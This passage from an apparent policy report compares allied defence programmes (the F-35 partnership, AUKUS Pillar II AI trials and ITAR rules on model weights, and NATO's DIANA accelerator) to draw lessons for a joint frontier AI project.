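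Ground crews use a logistics system called ALIS to plan missions, order parts and look up repairs. ALIS sent data back to the United States and to Lockheed, and some partners realised that the data could reveal when and where their aircraft were flying. According to internal Pentagon documents reported by Insinna (2019) in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program*, at least two countries threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data unless the Pentagon fixed this. The documents did not name the countries. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who led the programme, said that no partner had ever made such a threat to him.

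Both accounts could be true, since a government might have made the threat to someone other than Winter. In any case, the Pentagon took the complaint seriously. In August 2018 it gave Lockheed a $26 million contract for software that lets each country control which data leave its system, and partners began using it in 2019. The partners got what they wanted, but their request cost little and took little power away from the United States.

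All F-35 users share a pool of spare parts. In 2012 the programme decided that the US government would own each part until it was installed on an aircraft, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Partners therefore help pay for a stock that they don't own. They have some protection, because nearly 100 rules govern how members split the costs, and the programme can't depart from those rules without the consent of every affected member. American officials complain that this makes the support system hard to change.

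The pool also weakens each member's control over where its own products go, so no F-35 partner can block one particular customer as Germany did with the Typhoon. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop sending parts to Israel from a warehouse in the Netherlands, but the order did not apply to the rest of the pool. That September Britain suspended about 30 licences for arms exports to Israel because of the war in Gaza, but it exempted F-35 parts that went into the pool. Ministers argued that they could not keep parts from Israel without disrupting every other country's fleet.

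Partner countries have to wait for the central programme to deliver upgrades. The current package, Block 4, is over budget and years late. It depends on a new computer that the Pentagon had still not cleared for combat as of August 2026. Breaking Defense reported that American units could use the aircraft delivered over the previous two years only for training. Britain wants to fit its F-35s with two European-built missiles, Meteor and SPEAR 3, but both have to wait for Block 4. In 2025 the National Audit Office did not expect them before the early 2030s. With the Typhoon, by contrast, Britain could order an upgrade for its own fleet alone.

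Lockheed and other companies hold much of the technical data for repairing the F-35, and GAO has warned since 2014 that even the Pentagon never secured enough access to it. American mechanics cannot repair some of the corrosion on their F-35s without help from contractors. Members of an AI project that relied on a private laboratory could face the same problem unless they settled who owned the training methods before the work began.

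### Britain's threat to leave and Israel's better terms

Britain fought hardest for operational sovereignty. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the F-35 unless it received the technology to operate and maintain the aircraft on its own terms. The British were angrier because the Pentagon had just proposed cancelling a second engine for the F-35, which Rolls-Royce was developing with General Electric. The partners were negotiating the production agreement and declined to discuss technology transfer with GAO's auditors during the talks.

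In May 2006 George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, use and maintain the aircraft, and so keep operational sovereignty over it. Drayson signed the production agreement that December. The two governments did not publish the detailed assurances, so outsiders can judge them only by what followed. Britain flies its F-35s from its own carriers and decides when to use them. But it did not get the source code, it must wait for upgrades, and Washington cancelled the second engine in 2011. Britain seems to have won much more control over using the aircraft than over modifying it.

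Britain's threat to leave the F-35 programme had limited force, because leaving would have hurt Britain more than the United States. Its navy was planning two large carriers around the F-35, and no other modern fighter could land on them vertically.

Israel got more without becoming a partner. It agreed to pay about $50 million, a fortieth of Britain's contribution, as a "security cooperation participant", and had no staff in the programme office. But from the beginning, its terms included studies of how to fit Israeli systems to the aircraft. Its version, the F-35I, carries Israeli weapons and Israeli electronic warfare and communications equipment. Israel does heavy maintenance at home and has its own aircraft for testing modifications. It does not have the American source code, so its engineers add systems alongside the original software instead of rewriting it.

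Israel bought its F-35s largely with American military aid, which would normally suggest a weak bargaining position, but it had close political ties with Washington, companies that supply wings and helmets for the programme, and an air force whose combat experience the Americans valued. The formal levels of partnership were therefore a poor guide to how much independence a country would end up with. Israel's independence is still only partial, because it needs American engines and the shared pool of parts. If an alliance drew up similar levels for access to an AI model, the members with the best connections might also negotiate exceptions.

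### Turkey's removal

Turkey joined the programme in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 different parts, including sections of the fuselage and cockpit displays. Turkey was therefore reasonably well protected, to the extent that money, orders and factories could protect a junior member.

In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system, for about $2.5 billion. It had discussed buying the American Patriot system but could not agree on price and technology transfer. American officials objected to having the S-400 and the F-35 in the same country. The S-400's radars could repeatedly observe F-35s on routine flights, and Russia might use the recordings to learn how to detect them. Turkey proposed a joint working group to study the risk, but the United States refused.

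Lockheed handed over Turkey's first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States, where Turkish pilots were training. In June 2019 the acting US defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, gave Turkey until the end of July to cancel its purchase of the Russian S-400 air defence system. The first S-400 components landed near Ankara on 12 July. Five days later the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme.

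Turkish ministers protested that nothing in the partnership agreement allowed the others to expel a member for buying a Russian weapon. The protest made no practical difference because the aircraft were on American soil, the United States controlled the exports, and the other partners did not block the expulsion. The Pentagon's head of procurement, Ellen Lord, estimated that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion of future work. In 2020 the US Air Force bought eight aircraft that Lockheed had been building for Turkey.

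Turkish companies still delivered parts well after Turkey's removal, because Lockheed and the engine maker needed time to replace them. Lord put the cost of moving the work elsewhere at $500–600 million. Expelling a useful supplier was therefore expensive for the lead nation, but the cost was small for a programme of this size.

Turkey has found it difficult to rejoin the F-35 programme. In December 2019 Congress banned transfers of the aircraft to Turkey, as the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026) explains. The president can waive the ban only after certifying that Turkey no longer has the S-400, will not get another and has bought no other Russian equipment that would endanger the F-35. A year later the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency. A Turkish official reportedly said in 2025 that the sanctions had obstructed the purchase of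 some $20 billion in parts for the country's older F-16s.

In July 2026 Donald Trump said that he would lift the sanctions and "certainly" consider selling Turkey F-35s. Turkey had once expected to buy 100 as a partner. It was now asking to buy 40 as a customer, and was still asking in August, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some American groups want conditions that go far beyond the S-400. JINSA, an advocacy group that supports close American ties with Israel, recommends in *Flight Risk* (2025) that Turkey also restore normal relations with Israel, end its support for Hamas and respect the borders of Greece and Cyprus. Turkey has meanwhile ordered Typhoons and is developing its own fighter, the Kaan, but current versions use American engines, and members of Congress have tried to block the sale of those engines.

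The United States removed Turkey over a serious security concern, after warning it for two years and offering it another air defence system. A European government with no wish to buy Russian weapons could reasonably conclude that its own place was safe. But Turkey's stake in the programme gave it no vote on its expulsion. The United States decided what counted as disloyalty, and Congress later set the terms for Turkey's return.

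An AI project would face a similar case if a member installed Chinese equipment in a data centre that also held the project's model. The United States could keep Turkey's aircraft because it had never let them leave, but it would not be able to take back weights that a member already held. The Turkish case would therefore give a lead nation a strong reason not to hand over the weights.

### The "kill switch"

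In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. Europeans began to ask whether it could also disable their F-35s with a hidden "kill switch". A spokesman for the German radar company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that this was more than a rumour, but that grounding the aircraft through the mission planning system would be much simpler. Trump was also demanding Greenland from Denmark, and Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35.

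The Joint Program Office replied that there was no kill switch. Lockheed said it gave customers all the infrastructure and data they needed to sustain the aircraft. Officials in countries that had bought the F-35 agreed. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said the jet was not remote-controlled, and the Swiss defence ministry said Switzerland could use its aircraft without anyone's consent.

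Nobody has produced public evidence against these denials, and they are plausible. American forces fly the same aircraft, and a kill switch that an enemy might discover would endanger their own F-35 fleet, the largest in the world. One confirmed use would also ruin Lockheed's export business. But the partners have to take the denials largely on trust because they cannot read the source code.

The more important question is how long a partner could keep its F-35s flying if the United States stopped helping. The aircraft would still fly at first. Over time, their mission data would become outdated, spare parts would run out and faults would appear that only the manufacturer could fix. How quickly this happened would depend on the partner's stocks and how much it flew its aircraft. Iran kept some of its American F-14s flying for decades after the United States cut off support in 1979, by stripping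 some aircraft to repair others and smuggling in parts. The F-35 depends far more on software, and the American fleet's record shows that it is hard to keep ready even with full support.

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that a country could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, so that it would accept software from elsewhere, but he gave no details. Even if Dutch engineers managed it, they would still need parts, and they would have to test their changes on a complicated aircraft without the designers' help.

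The United States also depends on Britain, though less than Britain depends on it. Britain makes the tail for every F-35, and a British company makes the ejection seats. A president who cut Britain off would soon disrupt production in Texas. Turkey's case suggests that the United States could eventually replace such suppliers, but replacing Britain would take longer and cost more than replacing Turkey did.

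So far the worry has had a limited effect on governments' decisions. Canada ordered a review of its F-35 purchase in March 2025 and later joined GCAP as an observer, partly as a hedge. In August 2025 Spain ruled out buying the F-35. Most existing users have kept their aircraft and several have ordered more, which suggests that they consider the risk real but tolerable, or see no better alternative.

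An ally that could only send queries to an AI model hosted in the United States would be worse off than any F-35 owner, who at least has the aircraft. An ally that held the model's weights and had its own chips would be more like an F-35 partner cut off from upgrades. Its model would keep working as before, but newer ones would overtake it.

### Readiness and plans in late 2026

The American fleet is in poor condition. GAO found in June 2026 that US F-35s could perform all of their missions 25% of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 38% in 2021. They could perform at least one mission 44% of the time, down from 67%. The Air Force blamed part of the latest fall on new aircraft that arrived without working combat software, and the rest on scarce parts and corrosion. These figures cover only American aircraft. Other countries' F-35s may do better or worse, but they draw on the same pool of parts.

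The programme office admits that it bought aircraft for years without paying for enough parts and repair workshops. It now wants an extra $13.7 billion from the American services by 2031 and aims for a fully capable rate of 65% by 2030. It also plans to change the rules that decide who gets scarce parts first, which will matter to the partners at least as much as the money.

The office also does not know exactly what is in the pool. GAO's *F-35 Program* (November 2026) counted 26 million parts worth around $31 billion and called for stronger oversight of them. *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B* (Cook, 2026) reported that about 17,000 parts, worth some $1.3 billion, had no entry in the Pentagon's electronic property system. The contractors usually had their own records, which may be wrong or incomplete.

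Outsiders have less information about F-35 production and upgrades than they used to. GAO has reviewed the programme every year for more than two decades. In 2026 the Pentagon marked the whole annual report as "controlled unclassified information", a label that restricts who may see it, and for the first time there was no public version. In September a British defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that his department had not seen the report either (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*). In the previous edition, GAO found that Lockheed delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days.

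Britain does have staff inside the programme office who see much of the underlying information, and GAO could still publish its reports on readiness and spare parts. But Britain had no right to read the lead nation's own independent audit, even though it paid more for development than any other ally. Members of an AI project who want honest reports on safety or delays would be wise to include the right to read such audits in the treaty.

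On 22 October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed announced a ten-year framework for at least 850 more F-35s for the United States, plus aircraft for foreign customers. *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s* (Satam, 2026) explains that the framework is not yet a contract. The two sides still have to settle numbers and prices, and Congress has to approve it. On 1 December Shephard's *F-35 aircraft costs come under pressure as global fleets expand* still described the framework as a proposal.

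Planned production is 156 aircraft a year, or 1,560 over the decade. If the United States takes only 850, Lockheed will need foreign buyers for about 700. Those buyers would have considerable bargaining power over parts, data and upgrades if they negotiated as a group.

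## AUKUS Pillar II and its artificial intelligence trials

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, announced on 15 September 2021. Under Pillar I, Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. Under Pillar II, the three countries develop other military technology together, including AI. They have jointly built and exchanged AI models, so Pillar II is in some ways a closer precedent for an allied AI project than any joint fighter aircraft programme.

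The submarine programme has a definite product. Australia is due to take three used submarines from the US Navy and then build a new type based on a British design, with the first deliveries in the early 2040s. *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, contrasts Pillar II's record with the steady progress of the submarine programme, which has a detailed plan running to 2053.

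Pillar II has always been defined by a list of technologies. The 2021 list covered cyber, AI, quantum technology and undersea systems, and the leaders extended it in April 2022. The Australian Department of Defence now lists six areas: quantum technology, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI, and hypersonics (missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and defences against them). Two further workstreams cover innovation and information sharing.

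### Who pays for Pillar II

Pillar II seems to have no joint laboratory or general budget. Each government pays its own companies and military scientists, who then bring their equipment to shared trials. The partners also fund their own companies in the innovation challenges they run under a common AUKUS label. Australia, for example, awarded its A$6.2 million from the 2025 maritime challenge to three companies based in Australia, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026).

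Hypersonics is a partial exception. In November 2024 the three governments announced a $252 million pool for up to six series of test flights by 2028, and they let one another use their test sites.

In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, published a month before AUKUS existed, Stanley-Lockman (2021) thought that joint test sites might be the best technical choice for military AI, but that any plan to pool resources would soon run into disputes over coordination and budgets. Existing agreements already let the United States and several allies use each other's test sites for a fee, and she suggested extending that arrangement to AI.

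Separate budgets protect Pillar II from the kind of funding gap that held up GCAP, but they also mean that nobody has set aside money to turn a successful joint experiment into equipment. Each government has to decide separately whether to buy it, and their decisions may differ.

### What the partners shared and tested

The first AI trial took place on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, in southern England. According to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, the three countries combined their vehicles into one swarm that detected and tracked military targets in real time. The vehicles ran jointly developed AI models. The teams exchanged models between the countries' systems and retrained them in flight.

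Retraining in flight is useful because a model that has learned to recognise one kind of tank may miss another, or miss the same tank under a camouflage net. If a team can correct the model during the mission, the force doesn't have to wait for a supplier to issue a new version. F-35 partners have no comparable freedom to correct their aircraft's software themselves.

The Upavon partners therefore shared both models and the data for training them. But the official account described a demonstration and included no plan for any of the three forces to adopt the swarm. The partners later tested robotic ground vehicles in a project called TORVICE and took AI for drones to Project Convergence, a series of American exercises.

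The submarine-detection work has come closer to everyday use. All three countries fly the P-8A patrol aircraft, which drops floating sensors called sonobuoys that pick up underwater sound and transmit it by radio. In December 2023 the defence ministers announced that the partners would run common algorithms on the P-8A to process data from one another's sonobuoys. An Australian P-8A carried the algorithms for the first time in July 2025, during Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia. The Australian Department of Defence reports that the algorithms let crews find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone.

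The AUKUS partners shared the algorithms and some of the sensor data, and tested both on an aircraft already in service. The first deployment came nineteen months after the announcement. The Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026), issued in June, listed that deployment among the past year's achievements but did not mention routine use, so the algorithms were probably still on trial.

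Talisman Sabre 2025 also included a mock amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland. AUKUS personnel used autonomous aircraft, ground vehicles and boats to detect the landing force and slow it with simulated strikes. A military headquarters directed them. The partners shared control of the mission and tested whether their autonomy software worked on different machines. Japan joined them in another part of the exercise, which used sound signals to give tasks to a large underwater vehicle.

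The AUKUS partners have regularly practised controlling one another's machines remotely. In October 2024, during a series of exercises called Maritime Big Play, operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled vehicles off the American coast. A year later, more than 200 people tested about 30 systems in the same series.

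The 2026 demonstrations continued in this direction. The table draws on the Australian defence department's record, Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech* (2026), Rafidiarimanda's *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (2026), and Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026).

| 2026 exercise | What the partners shared | What they tested |
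|---|---|---|
| Army Warfighting Experiment, England, March | Mission and sensor data, through one command hub | Drones working across national systems |
| RIMPAC, Hawaii, July | Missions to protect seabed infrastructure | Remotely operated and autonomous undersea vehicles |
| Lanternfish, Australia, reported in July | A single surveillance network | Undersea vehicles and sensors from all three navies |
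| Maritime Big Play, California, October | A common test area for companies from all three countries | Software that predicts how well underwater communications will work, and software that lets underwater vehicles divide up tasks with less central control |

None of these accounts reports that a force has adopted the technology it tested, though the British communications software builds on systems that have supported the Royal Navy for over twenty years.

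The trials show that exchanging AI models among allies is technically feasible, and that the three governments could agree to do it within two years of founding AUKUS. But a model that recognises vehicles in drone video can do little else, though an ally that receives it learns something about the sender's sensors and targets. Sharing a frontier model's weights would also give the ally a system that can write software, plan operations and find weaknesses in computer networks. The United States might easily agree to exchange vehicle-recognition models but refuse to exchange frontier models.

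### The first signature project

On 30 May 2026, four years and eight months after AUKUS began, the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", its first flagship programme with funding and a delivery date. The partners will develop sensors, weapons and other payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, along with supporting systems. Each country keeps its own vehicles, but the payloads should work on all of them, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The planned missions include protecting seabed cables and pipelines, hunting submarines and clearing mines.

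Delivery is due to begin in 2027. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), the Australian minister, Richard Marles, said that all three countries would invest. His British counterpart, John Healey, admitted that on AUKUS "we talked too much and delivered too little", and committed more than £150 million, the only figure any of the three ministers gave for their country's contribution to the project. They did not say which payloads would arrive first, or how many. Shephard's *Five years on* describes the expected deliveries as "national systems", which suggests that even this project will end in three separate purchases.

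Payloads were a sensible choice for a first project because the partners do not have to agree on a single vehicle or on whose company should lead its design. That kind of dispute ended the FCAS fighter. An AI project could likewise begin with common data formats and test methods that each country applied to its own models. This would make the models easier to use together, but each country would still run its own AI programme.

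The first visible result came on 13 September 2026, when Britain's experimental undersea vehicle Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo off Scotland. Officials said neither country had fired a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel before. The test used an exercise torpedo without a live warhead and was meant to prove that the weapon and the vehicle could work together mechanically, electrically and in software.

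Rafidiarimanda, who writes a newsletter about AUKUS, notes that the launch has been presented as a milestone for the signature project. But the US Navy ran the work mainly with the Royal Navy, and had approved it in February, three months before the ministers announced the project. Australia contributed indirectly, by helping to develop the torpedo. The launch shows that two partners can combine their equipment quickly, but it is weaker evidence of what the signature project has added.

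Australia plans to spend up to A$1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Sharks, large undersea vehicles that its navy developed with the American company Anduril. Rafidiarimanda believes that Ghost Shark's part in AUKUS trials helped persuade Australia to buy it, which would mean that the joint programme strengthened a national one.

### Export rules and model weights

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the US State Department's rules for exporting military technology. They cover weapons, their parts, related software, and technical data such as designs and repair instructions. An American company normally needs a licence before it sends any of this abroad. Showing controlled data to a foreign colleague in an American office also counts as an export. The recipient needs further American permission before passing the item to a third country, even after building it into a product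 of its own.

These controls slowed foreign companies that wanted F-35 contracts, and they would have hindered Pillar II more, because engineers from three countries have to exchange software during its trials. In August 2024 the State Department created an exemption for Britain and Australia, which took effect that September. Approved organisations in the three countries can now exchange many controlled items without applying for a licence each time. The Australian government estimated that the exemption would cover more than 70% of ITAR-controlled defence exports from the United States to Australia.

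To qualify for the exemption, which made it easier to share technology within AUKUS, Australia had to tighten its own law on sharing it outside the partnership. It became a crime to supply certain controlled technology to many foreign nationals inside Australia without a permit, and some Australian researchers worried about how this would affect their work with colleagues from other countries.

It also leaves out technologies on an Excluded Technology List, for which companies still need licences. The list includes much missile technology and the details of anti-tamper features, which stop a foreign owner or an enemy from taking a weapon apart to learn how it works. The missile controls affect work on hypersonics, a Pillar II priority. At the Singapore meeting, the ministers promised to take steps to shorten the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’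 meeting held in Singapore* (2026).

How these rules would apply to model weights depends mostly on what the model is for. Weights trained to recognise submarines from sonobuoy recordings would probably count as controlled military software or technical data. An approved American laboratory could then send them to an approved British one without a licence, unless the sonar technology was on the excluded list. If the recordings were classified, the weights might be too, in which case the British laboratory would need cleared staff and secure computers.

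A general-purpose frontier model is more likely to fall under the US Commerce Department's controls on dual-use exports. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. An AI project could face both dual-use and military export controls, because a general model might become a military item if the project's members trained it further on targeting data.

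ITAR would also limit what a member could do with its copy. If Australia received an American military model and trained it further on Australian data, the new model would still be based on American weights. Australia would therefore probably need Washington's permission to give the new model to Japan, which has taken part in AUKUS trials but is outside the exemption. Australia could still share the file without permission, but it would risk losing access to American technology of every kind.

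Encryption can partly avoid the licensing problem. Under ITAR, sending unclassified data abroad does not count as an export if it is protected by strong end-to-end encryption, but giving someone the means to read it does. Forethought's plan to divide encrypted weights among the founding members might therefore meet few legal obstacles at first, at least for an unclassified model. But some members might still need a licence when they voted to decrypt the weights, perhaps in an emergency.

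### Whether the trials amount to progress

On 3 December 2026 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, a brief by Bryce Barros, one of its defence fellows. Barros accepts that Pillar II has created useful ways to cooperate and experiment, but warns that successful experiments do not by themselves give armed forces anything to use. He proposes that the partners start with a military problem they share, check whether existing equipment or different tactics could solve it, and experiment only on what remains. He would judge Pillar II by how well its equipment meets agreed needs and by the time from agreeing a need to first fielding the equipment, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

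The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) reported a growing view that Pillar II was a "solution in search of a problem" and had too many priorities to produce the quick results its founders wanted. The centre was more positive, and counted the work on export controls, procurement and certification as progress. It recommended that the partners field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, using technology that was nearly ready.

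The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026) is more favourable, saying that AUKUS has made "meaningful progress" in five years, though that judgement covers the submarines as well as Pillar II. *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026), by Charles Edel, who leads the CSIS Australia programme, credits the partners with building "the scaffolding for deterrence" but says they must now show that it can bear weight. A year earlier, he and Abraham Denmark, who had helped to set up AUKUS as a Pentagon official, called Pillar II's priorities "too broad and unfocused" (reported in The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn't focused, it may become just a pile*, 2025). Edel and Barros differ more in emphasis than about what has happened.

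The critics may slightly undervalue the AI trials. Stanley-Lockman points out that a deep-learning system that performs well in one test may not work in other conditions. Testing together shows allies whether a model works in both Wiltshire and Queensland, and a model that does is more trustworthy than one that has worked only in Wiltshire. But more than three years after Upavon, the partners have not announced that any jointly developed AI system is in regular service. Pillar II has done poorly so far on Barros's measure, and the 2027 payloads will be its first real test.

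The delay would matter more for a frontier AI project. Getting the P-8A algorithms from an announcement onto one aircraft took nineteen months, even though the partners already flew the P-8A and had long shared intelligence.

### The UK–US partnership of September 2026

In September 2026 Britain and the United States announced a separate partnership on military AI and autonomy. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) publicised the two countries' work alongside the torpedo launch. The partnership links Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that they will work on AI that both forces can use, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The British government had not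 published a timetable, budget or list of projects.

Neither government seems to have explained why Australia is not a member. The most likely reason is speed. The British taskforce reports directly to the head of the armed forces and is exempt from the usual financial and procedural controls, according to GovConExec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment*. Two offices that already have authority to act can start work without waiting for a third government to create a counterpart and approve each project. The announcement also came just before the two leaders' first meeting, which may have been another reason to limit it to their two countries.

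Before the new partnership, British and American defence laboratories had already signed a four-year agreement on AI and built a common platform for sharing data and algorithms (ITPro's *UK and US defence labs collaborate on mission-ready AI tech*). The new partnership suggests that Britain and the United States did not regard Pillar II as the only place for their joint AI work, even though Pillar II covers AI. It is not necessarily a snub to Australia or a rejection of AUKUS, since two-country agreements are common in military research and Australia has one with Britain on AI safety and security.

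Separate deals have a drawback for the smaller partners, who must each bargain alone. If the strongest member of an AI project negotiated access this way, the terms might vary as widely as they did for Britain, Israel and Turkey in the F-35 programme.

Britain is also hedging. In August 2026 it agreed to develop military AI with Ukraine and became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Its national spending has also grown. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* lists £4 billion for autonomy, a £900 million framework for software that helps commanders make decisions, and a £500 million unit to support British AI companies. In March 2026 the government told its departments to prefer British suppliers of AI. Tinline (2026) defends this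 hedging in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, arguing that American defence technology is the most advanced but reduces Britain's sovereignty somewhat, and that Britain can build its own AI without giving up the alliance.

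## NATO's DIANA accelerator and the purchase of Maven

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is a NATO body that helps small companies adapt civilian technology for military use. It does not build weapons or train AI models itself. NATO leaders agreed to create it in June 2021, and it opened its first competitions two years later. Its fields include AI, autonomy, quantum technology, biotechnology and several others. Unlike AUKUS Pillar II, which has no general budget, DIANA has joint funding. It also has its own staff, and all 32 NATO members belong to it.

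In 2025 NATO also bought a military AI system, the Maven Smart System, directly from the American company Palantir. The system combines military data and helps officers plan operations and choose targets. The contract went to a single company, whereas DIANA spreads small sums among companies in most member states.

### How a company passes through DIANA

DIANA starts each round by listing "challenges", which are military problems such as keeping communications working despite enemy jamming. Companies then propose technology that could help. According to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)*, the technology has to be dual-use and aimed mainly at commercial markets. *NATO DIANA* (2025), from the trade publication DSEI Gateway, says that it must already work at a basic level and that defence agencies must not be using it yet.

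A company accepted by DIANA receives a €100,000 grant and joins a six-month programme at an accelerator site, typically a university or research centre. It gives up no shares in return. Mentors advise it on technology and on selling to governments, and it meets investors and military users.

The Estonian site accepted twelve companies in 2026, according to Tehnopol's *Dual-use technologies moving towards adoption at the NATO DIANA Estonian accelerator*. One, from the Netherlands, uses satellite data to predict where vehicles can cross soft ground over the next seven days. Another, from Britain, detects deepfakes. In January the companies met Estonian border forces in Narva, and in March they presented their products to Estonian, British and French troops at an army base.

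Companies can also test their products at DIANA's network of more than 200 test centres, which are laboratories and field sites. DIANA sometimes pays for these tests on top of the first grant.

At the end of the first stage, DIANA picks a few companies for Mission Track, called Phase 2 in earlier cohorts. Each receives another €300,000 and help finding military customers. According to NATO, an armed force can use the Rapid Adoption Service to try a product in realistic conditions, have the company refine it and then buy it. DIANA cannot make any government buy a product; as in Pillar II, each government decides for itself and pays from its own budget.

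### Who runs DIANA and who pays

DIANA's board, which has one representative from each ally, sets the programme's general direction. A managing director in London runs the programme, and the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, has authority over both. Members split the cost by the formula they use for NATO's common budgets. DIANA had €30 million to spend in 2024 and asked members for €50 million for 2025, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). These sums leave out some national spending, such as what Estonian ministries and the city of Tallinn pay for the Estonian site.

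Members did not always pay DIANA on time, and at the end of 2024 they still owed €5.6 million for 2023 and €1.7 million for 2024. The delay did little harm because NATO's military budget had lent DIANA the money to get started. The GCAP fighter programme had no such reserve when Britain's funding was late.

DIANA also took four years from the leaders' decision to reach full operating capability, in June 2025. When it formally became a NATO body in July 2023, its managing director was the only permanent member of staff. Four years is reasonable for a new international organisation, but it would be too long for a frontier AI project.

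### The NATO Innovation Fund

The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund based in the Netherlands and separate from DIANA. It buys stakes in young companies, whereas DIANA gives grants. The fund plans to invest over 15 years and gives priority to companies that have been through DIANA.

Every ally belongs to DIANA, but joining the NATO Innovation Fund is optional. Canada became the fund's 25th member on 21 November 2026, and its €64.59 million took total commitments past €1.1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*). Canada had said in 2023 that it meant to join, so even this small commitment took three years. The United States, France, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia remain outside.

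The NATO Innovation Fund can invest directly only in companies from participating countries. Defense One (2023) noted that this ruled out American and Canadian companies at the time. France does not participate, so a French start-up can win a DIANA grant, but the fund cannot then buy a stake in it. The Canadian Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026) presents membership largely as a way to bring investment and skilled jobs to Canada. France and the United States already have large arms industries and many private investors, so they probably had less to gain from joining.

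The rule gives allies a reason to pay, and an AI project could do something similar by giving its models only to contributors. But the fund can manage without the United States because it needs only money from its members. An AI project without the United States would also lose access to most of the alliance's AI computing power.

### What the 2026 numbers amount to

DIANA received 3,680 applications for its 2026 programme and accepted 150 companies (4.1%) from 24 countries, according to NATO DIANA (2025). By September it had chosen 15 of the 150, from ten countries, for Mission Track (NATO DIANA, 2026), or about one in 245 of the original applicants.

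The programme has grown quickly, but only at the first stage.

| | Pilot cohort | 2025 cohort | 2026 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies accepted | 44 | 73 | 150 |
| Companies taken into the second stage | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Share taken into the second stage | 23% | 21% | 10% |

DIANA doubled its intake between 2025 and 2026 without increasing the number of companies it took forward to Mission Track. More start-ups now get an introduction to defence, but armed forces won't have many more finished products to choose from unless some of the other 135 companies find customers without Mission Track.

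The 150 first grants cost €15 million, and the 15 Mission Track grants add €4.5 million. These sums are small by the AI industry's standards. Microsoft alone planned about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is more than $19 million an hour, roughly what DIANA gave 150 companies in first grants for the year. The entire Innovation Fund, which has to last 15 years, would cover less than three days of that spending.

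Capital spending includes land and buildings as well as computers, and Microsoft uses its data centres for much more than training AI. Even if only a tenth of the total went on computing for frontier models, that would be about a thousand times DIANA's first grants. Belfield put the cost of a single frontier training run in 2024 at $10–100 million. To pay for a run near the bottom of that range, DIANA would have had to give one company all the money it spread across 150.

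NATO did not set up DIANA to pay for frontier models. A start-up can do useful work on a sensor or a route-planning program for €100,000, but a government that wants the alliance to have its own frontier model cannot count DIANA as a step towards one.

### Why adoption is harder than invention

Kadri Tammai, who leads DIANA's accelerator programme, told a conference in Munich in February 2026 that the main problem was an "adoption deficit" (NATO DIANA, 2026). DIANA's staff do not think the alliance is short of inventions. The organisers devoted the second day to adoption, with sessions on selling to defence ministries and large contractors.

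In January 2026 NATO reported that allies had adopted technology from more than 25 companies or tested it in operational conditions. That is a little over a fifth of the 117 companies in the first two cohorts. But the figure includes trials, such as a navy testing an underwater drone during an exercise, and NATO did not give a separate number for purchases.

James Appathurai, then head of DIANA, gave DSEI Gateway the example of Lobster Robotics. After the programme, the company won a contract from the Dutch defence ministry for its autonomous undersea vehicles, and it has worked closely with the Estonian navy. Lobster Robotics is Dutch, so its main success was a sale to its own government. That is useful, but it doesn't show that DIANA can get several allies to buy the same product.

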